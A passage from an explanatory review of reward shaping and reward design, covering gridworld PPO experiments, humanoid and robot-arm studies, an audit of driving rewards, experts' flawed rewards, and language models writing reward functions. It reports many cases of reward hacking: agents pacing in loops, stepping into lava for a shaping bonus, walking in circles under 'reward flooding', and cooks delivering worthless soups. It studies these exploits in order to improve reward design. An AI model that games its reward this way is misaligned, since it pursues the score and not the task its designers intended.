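| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
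| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. They went in loops in nearly every episode, like the 1998 bicycle agent. Pacing between two neighbouring cells takes six actions per round trip, because the agent has to turn round at each end, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, while a direct walk of 20 actions is worth about 1.7, including the bonus on the way. Pacing over a longer stretch earns even more, since the agent spends less of its time turning. The agents evidently learned to do this, because they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in an episode that timed out, while pacing between two cells for 324 steps can't earn more than about 6.4.

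So the one-sided bonus changed the optimal policy, and these agents learned behavior that the reward function scored highly. A bonus several times smaller might have been harmless, but the study tested only one size.

Neither potential changes the optimal policy, but they had very different effects. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and p = 0.010, corrected for multiple comparisons). It also beat no shaping, convincingly with the small view but barely with the large one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping.

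The reason seems to be the opening. Late in training, agents without shaping ran out of time and rarely died in the lava, and 88% of those episodes ended with the agent still on the near side. With the large view, 23% of the final test episodes ended that way for agents with the straight-line potential, and 6% for those with the shortest-path potential, whose path leads through the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 drone study with a similar gap. At the highest speed, the drone succeeded in 43.75% of flights with a shortest-path distance and in none with a straight-line one, though that study didn't use the potential-based formula.

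On the wall task with the large view, unshaped agents already did so well that shaping could do little to help. With the small view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (0.82 against 0.94, p = 0.002), one of the most statistically secure results in the study. Khabibullaev and Dandekar barely discuss this result, but it is direct evidence that a term can preserve the optimum and still harm learning.

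A designer needs the whole map to compute the shortest path. The agent never sees that map, so the potential gives it information it otherwise lacks. The study has no condition in which agents get the same information another way, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the shaping itself.

### A reward for falling into lava

Both potentials made agents die more often early on. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps:

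| View | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trace the increase to the rule that terminal states must have a potential of 0. Lava is a terminal state, and every nonterminal state here has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into the lava from there raises it to 0, which earns 0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would step into the lava.

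Over a whole episode, an agent that dies in the lava collects the same discounted shaping total, 1, as an agent that reaches the goal. Only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so the optimal policy avoids the lava. However, the agent that dies gets much of its shaping total at once, while the agent that reaches the goal gets it gradually. An untrained agent has hardly ever earned the task reward, and until it does, that single shaping reward is one of the largest rewards it has received.

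This jump is about the same size for both potentials, so it can't explain why agents with the large view died so much more often under the straight-line one. A likely reason is that the straight-line potential can keep rewarding an agent that has walked past the opening along the edge of the lava, whereas the shortest-path potential penalizes every step past the opening. The study didn't test this explanation.

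Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep agents away from the lava by subtracting 0.118 from the straight-line potential of the cells next to it. Agents learned no faster, and the early death rate was 0.563. Under the shaping formula, such a term can't deter the fatal step. The agent loses about 0.118 when it walks up to the lava, but it gets the same amount back when it falls in, because the potential's jump to 0 is now larger. The agent also loses reward when it approaches the opening, which lies in the same line as the lava.

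Agents with the one-sided bonus had the lowest early death rate in the study, 0.077, because they spent their time pacing. A designer who checked only for deaths would have chosen that reward function, even though it was the worst one tested.

### Earning reward by standing still

In the wall task with the small view, 3 of the 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. They looped until time ran out in almost every episode. The other 7 reached success rates of 94% to 100%, and all 10 unshaped agents learned the task.

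One possible cause was the small reward, $(\gamma - 1)\,\Phi(s')$, that a negative potential adds to every ordinary step, whether or not the agent moves. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1 at the start, an agent that stands still there receives 0.01 per step, and one that stands still closer to the goal receives less.

These payments can't make waiting more rewarding than finishing when rewards are discounted. Their undiscounted total can reach 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. In the three failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

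The undiscounted sum could matter because PPO gives most weight to the next few steps, rather than just comparing the discounted returns of whole episodes. With this study's settings, the weight on later events falls below one half after 12 steps. For the rest, PPO relies on the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future return. The software also rescaled all rewards during training according to how large they had been so far.

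To test the idea, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state and left the terminal states at 0. This lowers the reward for each step between non-terminal states by 0.01, so standing still at the start now earns no reward and standing still nearer the goal earns a small negative one. The reward for a step into a terminal state falls by 1. The discounted total falls by exactly 1 for every episode that ends at the goal and by 0.96 for an episode that times out, so the ranking of policies hardly changes.

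With the shifted potential, two of the ten agents never learned, and on average the agents looped about as often as before. The small reward therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The shift also reduced the reward for the step that reaches the goal. The shortest path is 12 moves long, so under the original potential the last step earned about 0.94 for the task and 0.08 in shaping. Under the shifted potential, the shaping for that step was −0.92, which reduced its total reward to about 0.03, although the agent still received credit for the route on earlier steps. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents trained with the shifted potential were still succeeding less than 5% of the time, compared with three under the original potential.

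Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, the rescaling of rewards and the critic, but tested neither. If the critic's estimates were lower by exactly the potential Φ with shaping than without it, Φ would cancel out of the errors PPO learns from, as it does in tabular Q-learning. But Φ depends on where the agent is on the map, and the critic's input is only the 5-by-5 patch of cells. The critic may therefore be unable to learn Φ, in which case the shaping never fully cancels.

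Chance may also have contributed. The planned comparison between the shortest-path potential and no shaping in this setting gave p = 0.22, and ten runs are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 3 in 10 from one of 2 in 10. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the shift experiment after seeing the loops, and they treat it as exploratory. They also found no clear evidence that shaping helps more, or less, when the agent sees less. Their preregistered measure for this was the number of steps from the opening to the goal, which was only 6 to 14, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

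### Why adding a constant can matter

For a different learning algorithm, a constant added to the potential can decide whether an agent learns in time. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for Q-learning. Suppose the agent starts with the same estimate $Q_0$ for every action. After it first tries an action and gets a total reward of $r$, the estimate moves towards $r + \gamma Q_0$. It therefore rises if

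$$r > (1 - \gamma)\,Q_0$$

and falls if $r$ is smaller. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, so helpful shaping has to raise the estimates for steps that increase the potential and lower them for the rest.

If the agent's estimates start at 0, good steps need a positive total reward and bad steps a negative one. If the task gives a reward of −1 per step and the potential lies between 0 and 1, every ordinary step has a negative total, so the agent rates a good action it has tried below a bad one it hasn't.

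Even with a perfect potential, agents can learn slowly if their starting value estimates are too high or too low. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential, so the best action in each state earned exactly 0. Agents with starting estimates of 0 learned the route quickly, and estimates of 0.01 made their behaviour steadier. With estimates of 1 or −1, agents hadn't settled on the route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every action does worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If they start too low, a poor action can do better than estimated, and the agent keeps choosing it.

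Their remedy is to add $b/(\gamma - 1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds $b$ to the reward for every ordinary step. The best $b$ is $(1 - \gamma)Q_0$ minus the task's usual reward per step. In a second set of grid experiments, with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if $b$ had this value.

The results were less consistent when every step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of 0, $b$ is 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal states must keep a potential of 0, so ending an episode in any way brings a shaping reward of about 20, similar to the one for jumping into the lava but far larger. Müller and Kudenko also treat a state in which time runs out as terminal. Some of their agents learned very quickly, but others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out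 of time.

With neural networks, the starting estimates vary and can't be set as precisely, but the direction of the shift still mattered. In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Shaping sped up learning when $b$ was zero or negative and ruined it when $b$ was positive. In Mountain Car, an agent loses 1 for every step until the car gets up a hill. Agents solved this task reliably only when $b$ was 0 or 1, and 1 worked best, consistent with the formula.

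### From grids to humanoids and robot arms

A small grid is well suited to identifying causes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could calculate the reward an agent gets from a loop, and since only the reward differed between conditions, the one-sided bonus must have stopped those 20 agents from learning. But a grid is a poor guide to how large or how common such effects are elsewhere, so their failure rate of 3 in 10 can't serve as an estimate for a robot. They also used agents without memory and a single set of PPO settings, which they didn't tune for each reward.

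In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on a much harder problem, training a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. All agents had the same baseline reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky or strained movement. Some also earned direct rewards for an upright body, a height near 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. Others had the same three quantities as potentials, so they earned reward only for improving them. There were ten runs of each kind.

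The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster and scored slightly higher on the baseline reward. Their results varied much less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The larger advantage of potential-based shaping was that it was easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct terms had large weights, agents gave up baseline reward to collect them. The term for an upright body was the most harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms were far less sensitive to their weights.

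The published weights suggest that this is because the direct terms compete with the task even at their tuned values. These terms can add up to 11 to the reward on every step, not far below the 15 available for matching the commanded speeds. Agents with the direct height term ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. Those with the potential-based version settled at 0.639 metres, presumably because that height suited their running better.

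Agents trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell on fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected both problems, and the agents with direct shaping matched the commanded speeds most closely.

Jeon and colleagues gave up the exact guarantee to get these results. Training became unstable when they included the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they left it out there and kept it in the rest of the algorithm. Müller and Kudenko's analysis shows that the correct formula can cause trouble because, when the potential is positive, it gives a negative reward for an improvement smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.9, the robot would have to improve by more than 0.009 in a single step, which lasts a hundredth of a second, to earn a positive reward. Without the discount factor, the bonus for staying in good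 states is at most 0.06 per step here, which is tiny compared with the 15 for the task.

Later experiments with robot arms made the same kind of comparison with a less reliable source of shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, had a small AI model judge which of two images showed a task, such as opening a microwave, closer to completion. A neural network turned these judgements into a score for each image. Some agents received this score added directly to the task reward, and others received it as a potential.

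The potential improved on the task reward alone in all five main tasks. The direct score helped about as much in two of them, but kept agents from learning good policies in the other three. In one of those three, pressing a button, agents also learned faster with the potential than with a detailed reward function written by people, although the model's judgements were right only 59% of the time. Each method had five runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

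Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered agents away from the goal, and at first they did worse than agents without shaping. They still learned the task and overtook the unshaped agents, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore.

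## Studies of how people and language models write rewards

The researchers in these experiments chose each reward function to make a comparison. Designers who want a working agent may write different ones, so other researchers have audited published reward functions and watched experts at work. Language models now write reward functions too, and three studies from 2026 provide some evidence on whether they make the same mistakes as people.

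### An audit of reward functions for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving: all they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus a few from venues devoted to driving. They studied ten closely and had to write to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described the problem its agent had to solve.

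They then applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | rewards for how the agent behaves, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Wrong preferences | two outcomes that the reward function ranks differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
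| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | how often the agent may fail before doing nothing scores higher | none of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| 4. Loopholes | bad behaviour in trained agents that earns reward | one mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | things people care about that earn and cost nothing | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | two terms that measure the same outcome | no count |
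| 7. Trial and error | a designer who adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | no mention of the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms encouraged behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the optimal policy. Only one mentioned a drawback. Its racing cars stayed in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the best line. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, and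 two other papers were borderline.

The second check needs only the formula and some arithmetic. It compares a car that drives well for half its trip and then crashes with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour gained in speed. It subtracts 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 for maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometre route at 60 kilometres per hour, the returns are:

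| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 | 501 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Nearly all of the 501 is partial credit for the first half of the trip. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 to make crashing worse than staying parked.

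A car that can drive perfectly still earns the most by arriving, so the wrong ranking doesn't affect it. The ranking matters for an imperfect driver, which has to choose between driving badly and not driving. The third check therefore asks what share of trips, $p$, must succeed before driving scores as well as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

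where $G$ is the return. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection was one of the two that ranked a crash last. Its returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash, so $p$ = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. A car that crashes once for every five successful crossings is as good as one that never moves. The strictest reward function of the nine, for driving through crowds, tolerates one crash for every 25 successes. On its 40-metre routes, that is about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 gets about 2,000 times as far between collisions.

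The comparison is rough. It leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. But these limitations can't account for a gap of that size.

A designer might argue for a small collision penalty because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a large penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves. They didn't test either idea.

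They also show that credit for progress can be wrong even without a crash. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same progress on average and so earn the same credit for it, but most people would much prefer the second.

The audit found no agents driving in circles. Knox and colleagues think this is because designers had already found the worst loopholes by trial and error. A designer who watches trained agents will notice a car driving in circles, but is less likely to notice that the reward function gives a higher reward for crashing than for staying parked.

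### What experts write in an hour

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed practitioners had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers also watched 30 people design reward functions by trial and error. The participants were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities. The study called them experts, but passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

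The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

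Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They had to train at least three agents and think aloud as they worked. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose agents did best were to get another $10. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, so nobody needed shaping, but 97% of the participants added it. Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether that policy scored as well on the task metric as the best possible policy. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the positions would vary, so the 16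 reward functions (53%) that failed with opposite corners did not correctly specify the task.

The main cause was that participants judged each state on its own. Most of them (83%) rated how good it was to be in a state and used the rating as the reward. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that getting rid of thirst mattered more than getting rid of hunger:

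| State | Task metric | This participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are reasonable as ratings, because an agent has to drink before it can eat. But the agent maximises a total, and it can collect the 0.3 on every step it stays at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, the optimal policy is to drink forever and never eat, just as the agent in the corridor waited beside the goal. An agent that goes for the food earns 0.3 on each step of the way there, or 2.7 in all. It then eats for about nine steps before it gets thirsty, earning about 9, and loses 9 on the walk back. That leaves about 2.7 for nearly 30 steps, or 0.1 per step (less if it gets thirsty on the way to the food), compared with 0.3 per step for staying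 at the water and drinking.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Knox and Stone had found the same short-sightedness in non-experts.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that works mainly with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*. A reward function is overfitted if another reward function does worse with the designer's algorithm and settings but better across the wider range that people might use.

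One experiment tested how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the learning algorithm's settings. It trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, changing only the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the agent's estimates. Each reward function's score was the total number of training steps on which its agents were not hungry. The rankings barely agreed across settings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For example, one reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in the other three states. Its average score was about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

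Part of this disagreement arises because changing γ can change which policy is optimal, as it did in the corridor, and not because of how the agents learn. Some of these reward functions may therefore have specified a different task at each setting. A comparison of four algorithms, which partly avoids this problem, used 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that were valid in the easier grids. The correlations between pairs of algorithms were again low, from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 was the unshaped task metric.

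Chance also lowers such correlations, because each score was an average of only ten runs. One reward function first averaged about 232,000 with one neural-network algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a difference that is still large but much less extreme.

Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier grids. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier attempt scored at least 20,000 higher than the submitted one with any of the three. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. One participant rejected a reward function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored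 1,031.

The 68% figure probably overestimates serious overfitting. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per 200-step episode, and each participant had many chances to exceed it, across several earlier attempts and three algorithms. The test also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it can't confirm that the final choice was the better one under those conditions.

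Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. Designers can then adjust the second freely and still use the first to compare algorithms fairly.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

At least 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward function that was right for some grids and wrong for others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a way for an agent to cope with this, by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent assumes that the reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind, and stays uncertain about everything that couldn't have been tested in that environment.

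Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the agent crosses, with weights $w$. The designer writes down other weights, $\tilde w$. An agent that follows them in the training environment collects average feature totals $\tilde\phi$. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\big),$$

so the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces scores well on the true one. The number β says how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

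$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

For example, suppose a designer can write one of two reward functions. The first sends a robot around three cells of grass, and the second sends it straight across. If the true reward for each grass cell is −1, going around is better by 3. With β = 1, the designer then writes the first function with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 0.95. If the true reward is +1 per cell, that probability is 0.05. A robot that starts with even odds on these two true rewards and receives the first function therefore assigns probability 0.95 to a true reward of −1.

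Suppose the robot meets lava, which wasn't on the training map. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or fatal, so that reward doesn't change the robot's initial beliefs about lava. The robot therefore samples possible true rewards and scores each cell of a route by the lowest value any of them gives it. If even one makes lava terrible, the robot goes around it.

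Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots that inferred the designer's wishes with robots that took the reward literally, in a grid world where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava directly. In another, two sets of sensors agreed during training, but lava looked like the target to one set and like grass to the other. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava existed. The robots that inferred the designer's wishes entered the lava less often. Both kinds did worse when the reward relied on a program that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the program had no category for lava.

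A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They would like the robot to ask the designer about new things. The method has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers, which is slow in a complex environment. It also works only if some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to the true reward.

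The test involved no human designers, and the method assumes that designers' mistakes are unsystematic. The Hungry Thirsty results are evidence against that assumption. Five of the 30 reward functions failed even in the easiest grids, and most participants reasoned in the same mistaken way. If a reward function makes the agent drink forever in the environment it was written for, the method will infer that the designer wants that.

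Booth and colleagues mention two later developments. In the method of Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a common one. The method of He and Dragan (2021) searches for environments where the current reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can revise the reward. For Hungry Thirsty, such a search might have found the grids with food and water in opposite corners.

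### Language models as designers

Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions as Python code from a description of each task. They trained agents with PPO on nine grid tasks, with ten runs per condition. In one condition the model had a single attempt. In another it could revise its code up to three times, each time after seeing the results of a 500-episode trial. These are the average success rates on five of the tasks, in percent:

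| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Fetch a key, open a door, pick up a box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Cross four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

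In the last two tasks, agents did best without any shaping. In the first, single attempts tended to work very well or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the generated reward functions, using the same five random seeds for each, and estimated that the choice of reward function accounted for 96% of the variation.

The most damaging error was in a generated reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned about as much as reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. Like the participants who rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, the model rewarded something useful without accounting for how often the agent could collect the reward.

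The model also made mistakes from working with unfamiliar code, such as using the wrong number for an action. These disappeared when the instructions described the interface completely. A few other reward functions were too weak to have any effect. This classification comes from reading examples of the code, so it doesn't show how often each error occurs.

People still make such errors in code that many others rely on. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied Overcooked, a popular test of cooperation in which two cooks prepare soup. In their set-up, only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, which the cooks share equally. The simulator's built-in shaping adds 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not anyone has ordered that soup. A cook who adds all three onions and picks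 up the soup earns 9 + 5 + 10 = 24 once it is delivered, or 8 per onion. A one-onion soup earns 3 + 5 = 8, also 8 per onion, and requires much less cooperation. In 150 test episodes, agents trained with this shaping delivered 407 soups, of which 386 contained a single onion and none earned the delivery reward.

### What automatic checks catch

The simplest automatic check compares the reward with the task metric. During revisions, Wang and colleagues had a program warn the model of possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward per episode was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded. This check flags agents that walk in circles, but also agents that are making good progress and haven't succeeded yet. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

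The check failed in simulated running tasks. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning every time. In response, the model removed shaping terms that had been helping. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with one that tested for falling or stagnant returns, which ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the agents.

Even in the grid tasks, much of the improvement came from general advice. In the corridor task, success was 11.5% when the model received only the numerical results and 70.7% when it also received a fixed list of common failures to avoid. Adding the specific warnings raised success to 86.7%, but with ten runs per condition, this further increase could easily be due to chance.

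A stricter comparison gave the model the same advice and a full description of the interface from the start. Wang and colleagues ran it on the first two tasks in the table with three language models. These are the success rates before and after revision, in percent:

| Language model | Key, door and goal | Key along a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 → 94.6 | 52.1 → 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 → 99.9 | 84.2 → 99.9 |
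| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 → 99.6 | 62.7 → 77.9 |

None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the same number of training episodes, Haiku did at least as well when it wrote two reward functions, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings. The evidence that automatic warnings help is therefore weak, but good instructions clearly help.

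Urgun and Gungor check the reward function itself with a program that replays a recorded moment from a cooking game twice, once with a cook acting and once with both cooks standing still. The difference in reward shows whether the reward function favours the action. Under the built-in shaping, picking up a worthless soup earned 5 more than doing nothing, so the program flagged it. In a second game, where two agents must collect each item of food together, the program measured how much credit each agent got for joint progress.

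A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to revise the reward functions. Other versions of the search used the same model without them. The table gives average results over five training runs for two Overcooked kitchens, in points, and for the food-collecting game, as a share of the maximum:

| Reward | Divided kitchen | Two separate kitchens | Food collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
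| Written by people | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Model with training records only | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Model with tools, no measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Model with tools and measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The measurements seem to have helped most in the divided kitchen, where the search without them started from the same faulty shaping and ended 50 points lower. But Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so luck in the search may explain part of the difference. Luck in training matters too, since agents retrained on the winning reward function with five other random seeds averaged about 68 instead of 87, close to the 65.6 for the reward written by people.

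The check shares a weakness with the participants' ratings because both assess one step at a time. The model's first attempt at the divided kitchen penalized both worthless cooking and worthless pickups. This corrected both measurements, but the agents then scored nothing. They began to deliver proper soups after the model also shared the credit for putting useful ingredients in the pot.

In this kitchen, one cook can reach the onions and the other can reach the pot, so the first has to pass onions across a counter. Under the winning reward function, each useful onion put in the pot earned 4.5 for the cook at the pot and 1.5 for the cook who supplied it. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook at the pot and changed nothing else, the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the other cook stopped supplying onions. This effect would disappear if both cooks learned from the team's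 total reward instead of their own.

Neither study tested its final reward functions with a different learning algorithm. A language model that revises its code until the agents perform well is also designing by trial and error, so its rewards could be as overfitted as the human experts'.

### Turning ratings into potentials

Another approach limits the harm that a designer's mistakes can do. Müller and Kudenko built potentials from vision-language models' judgements of which of two images showed more progress, and they also measured how accurate those judgements were. For each of seven robot tasks, they took 100 images and asked about every pair in both orders, making 10,000 questions per task. The models were right between 48% and 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the image in the same position.

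One model had a strong bias towards whichever image came second. For a task that involved opening a window, it chose the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a consistent model would have picked the first image once and the second image once. This model was therefore consistent on at most 13% of the pairs. Asking each question in both orders is an easy way to check consistency automatically, without needing correct answers.

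The judgements were no better than chance for opening a door or a drawer. Agents that used them as a potential still did slightly better than agents without shaping. In the test with artificial judgements, agents learned clearly faster once about 60% of the judgements were right.

These models rate how good each state looks, as most participants in Hungry Thirsty did, but their ratings enter the reward differently. The participant who gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty could have kept all four ratings, used them as potentials and left the task metric as the reward. With γ = 0.99, each step spent drinking at the water would then earn 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 instead of 0.3, and the optimal policy would still be to go and eat.

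## Training reports on partial credit for language-model agents

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, for example to solve programming problems or repair software. The usual reward is 1 if the finished work passes every test and 0 otherwise. In several training reports from 2026, developers added partial credit. One model learned almost nothing useful, while others clearly improved.

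### Scoring rollouts against each other

According to Yang and colleagues, two algorithms dominate this kind of training. One is PPO, which relies on a critic to estimate future return. The other, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no critic. The model makes several complete attempts at the same task, called *rollouts*, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Rollout $i$ gets the score

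$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive score makes the rollout's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If only one rollout in a group of eight passes, it scores 2.65 and each of the seven failures scores −0.38. A program one typo away from correct gets the same −0.38 as an empty file. If all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

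A model that passes with probability $p$ fails all $G$ rollouts of a group with probability $(1-p)^G$. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that with eight rollouts per group, such failures waste 66% of groups at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. Sixteen rollouts reduce the 66% to 44% but require twice as much sampling.

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If the model instead passes half its attempts on one task in ten and never passes the others, its average pass rate is still 5%, but about 90% of groups are wasted, and larger groups hardly help.

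Many training programs discard groups with identical rewards and generate new ones. If 66% of groups are discarded, the program has to generate about three for each one it keeps, and at 92% it has to generate about thirteen. Discarding these groups also concentrates training on tasks that the model can already solve sometimes.

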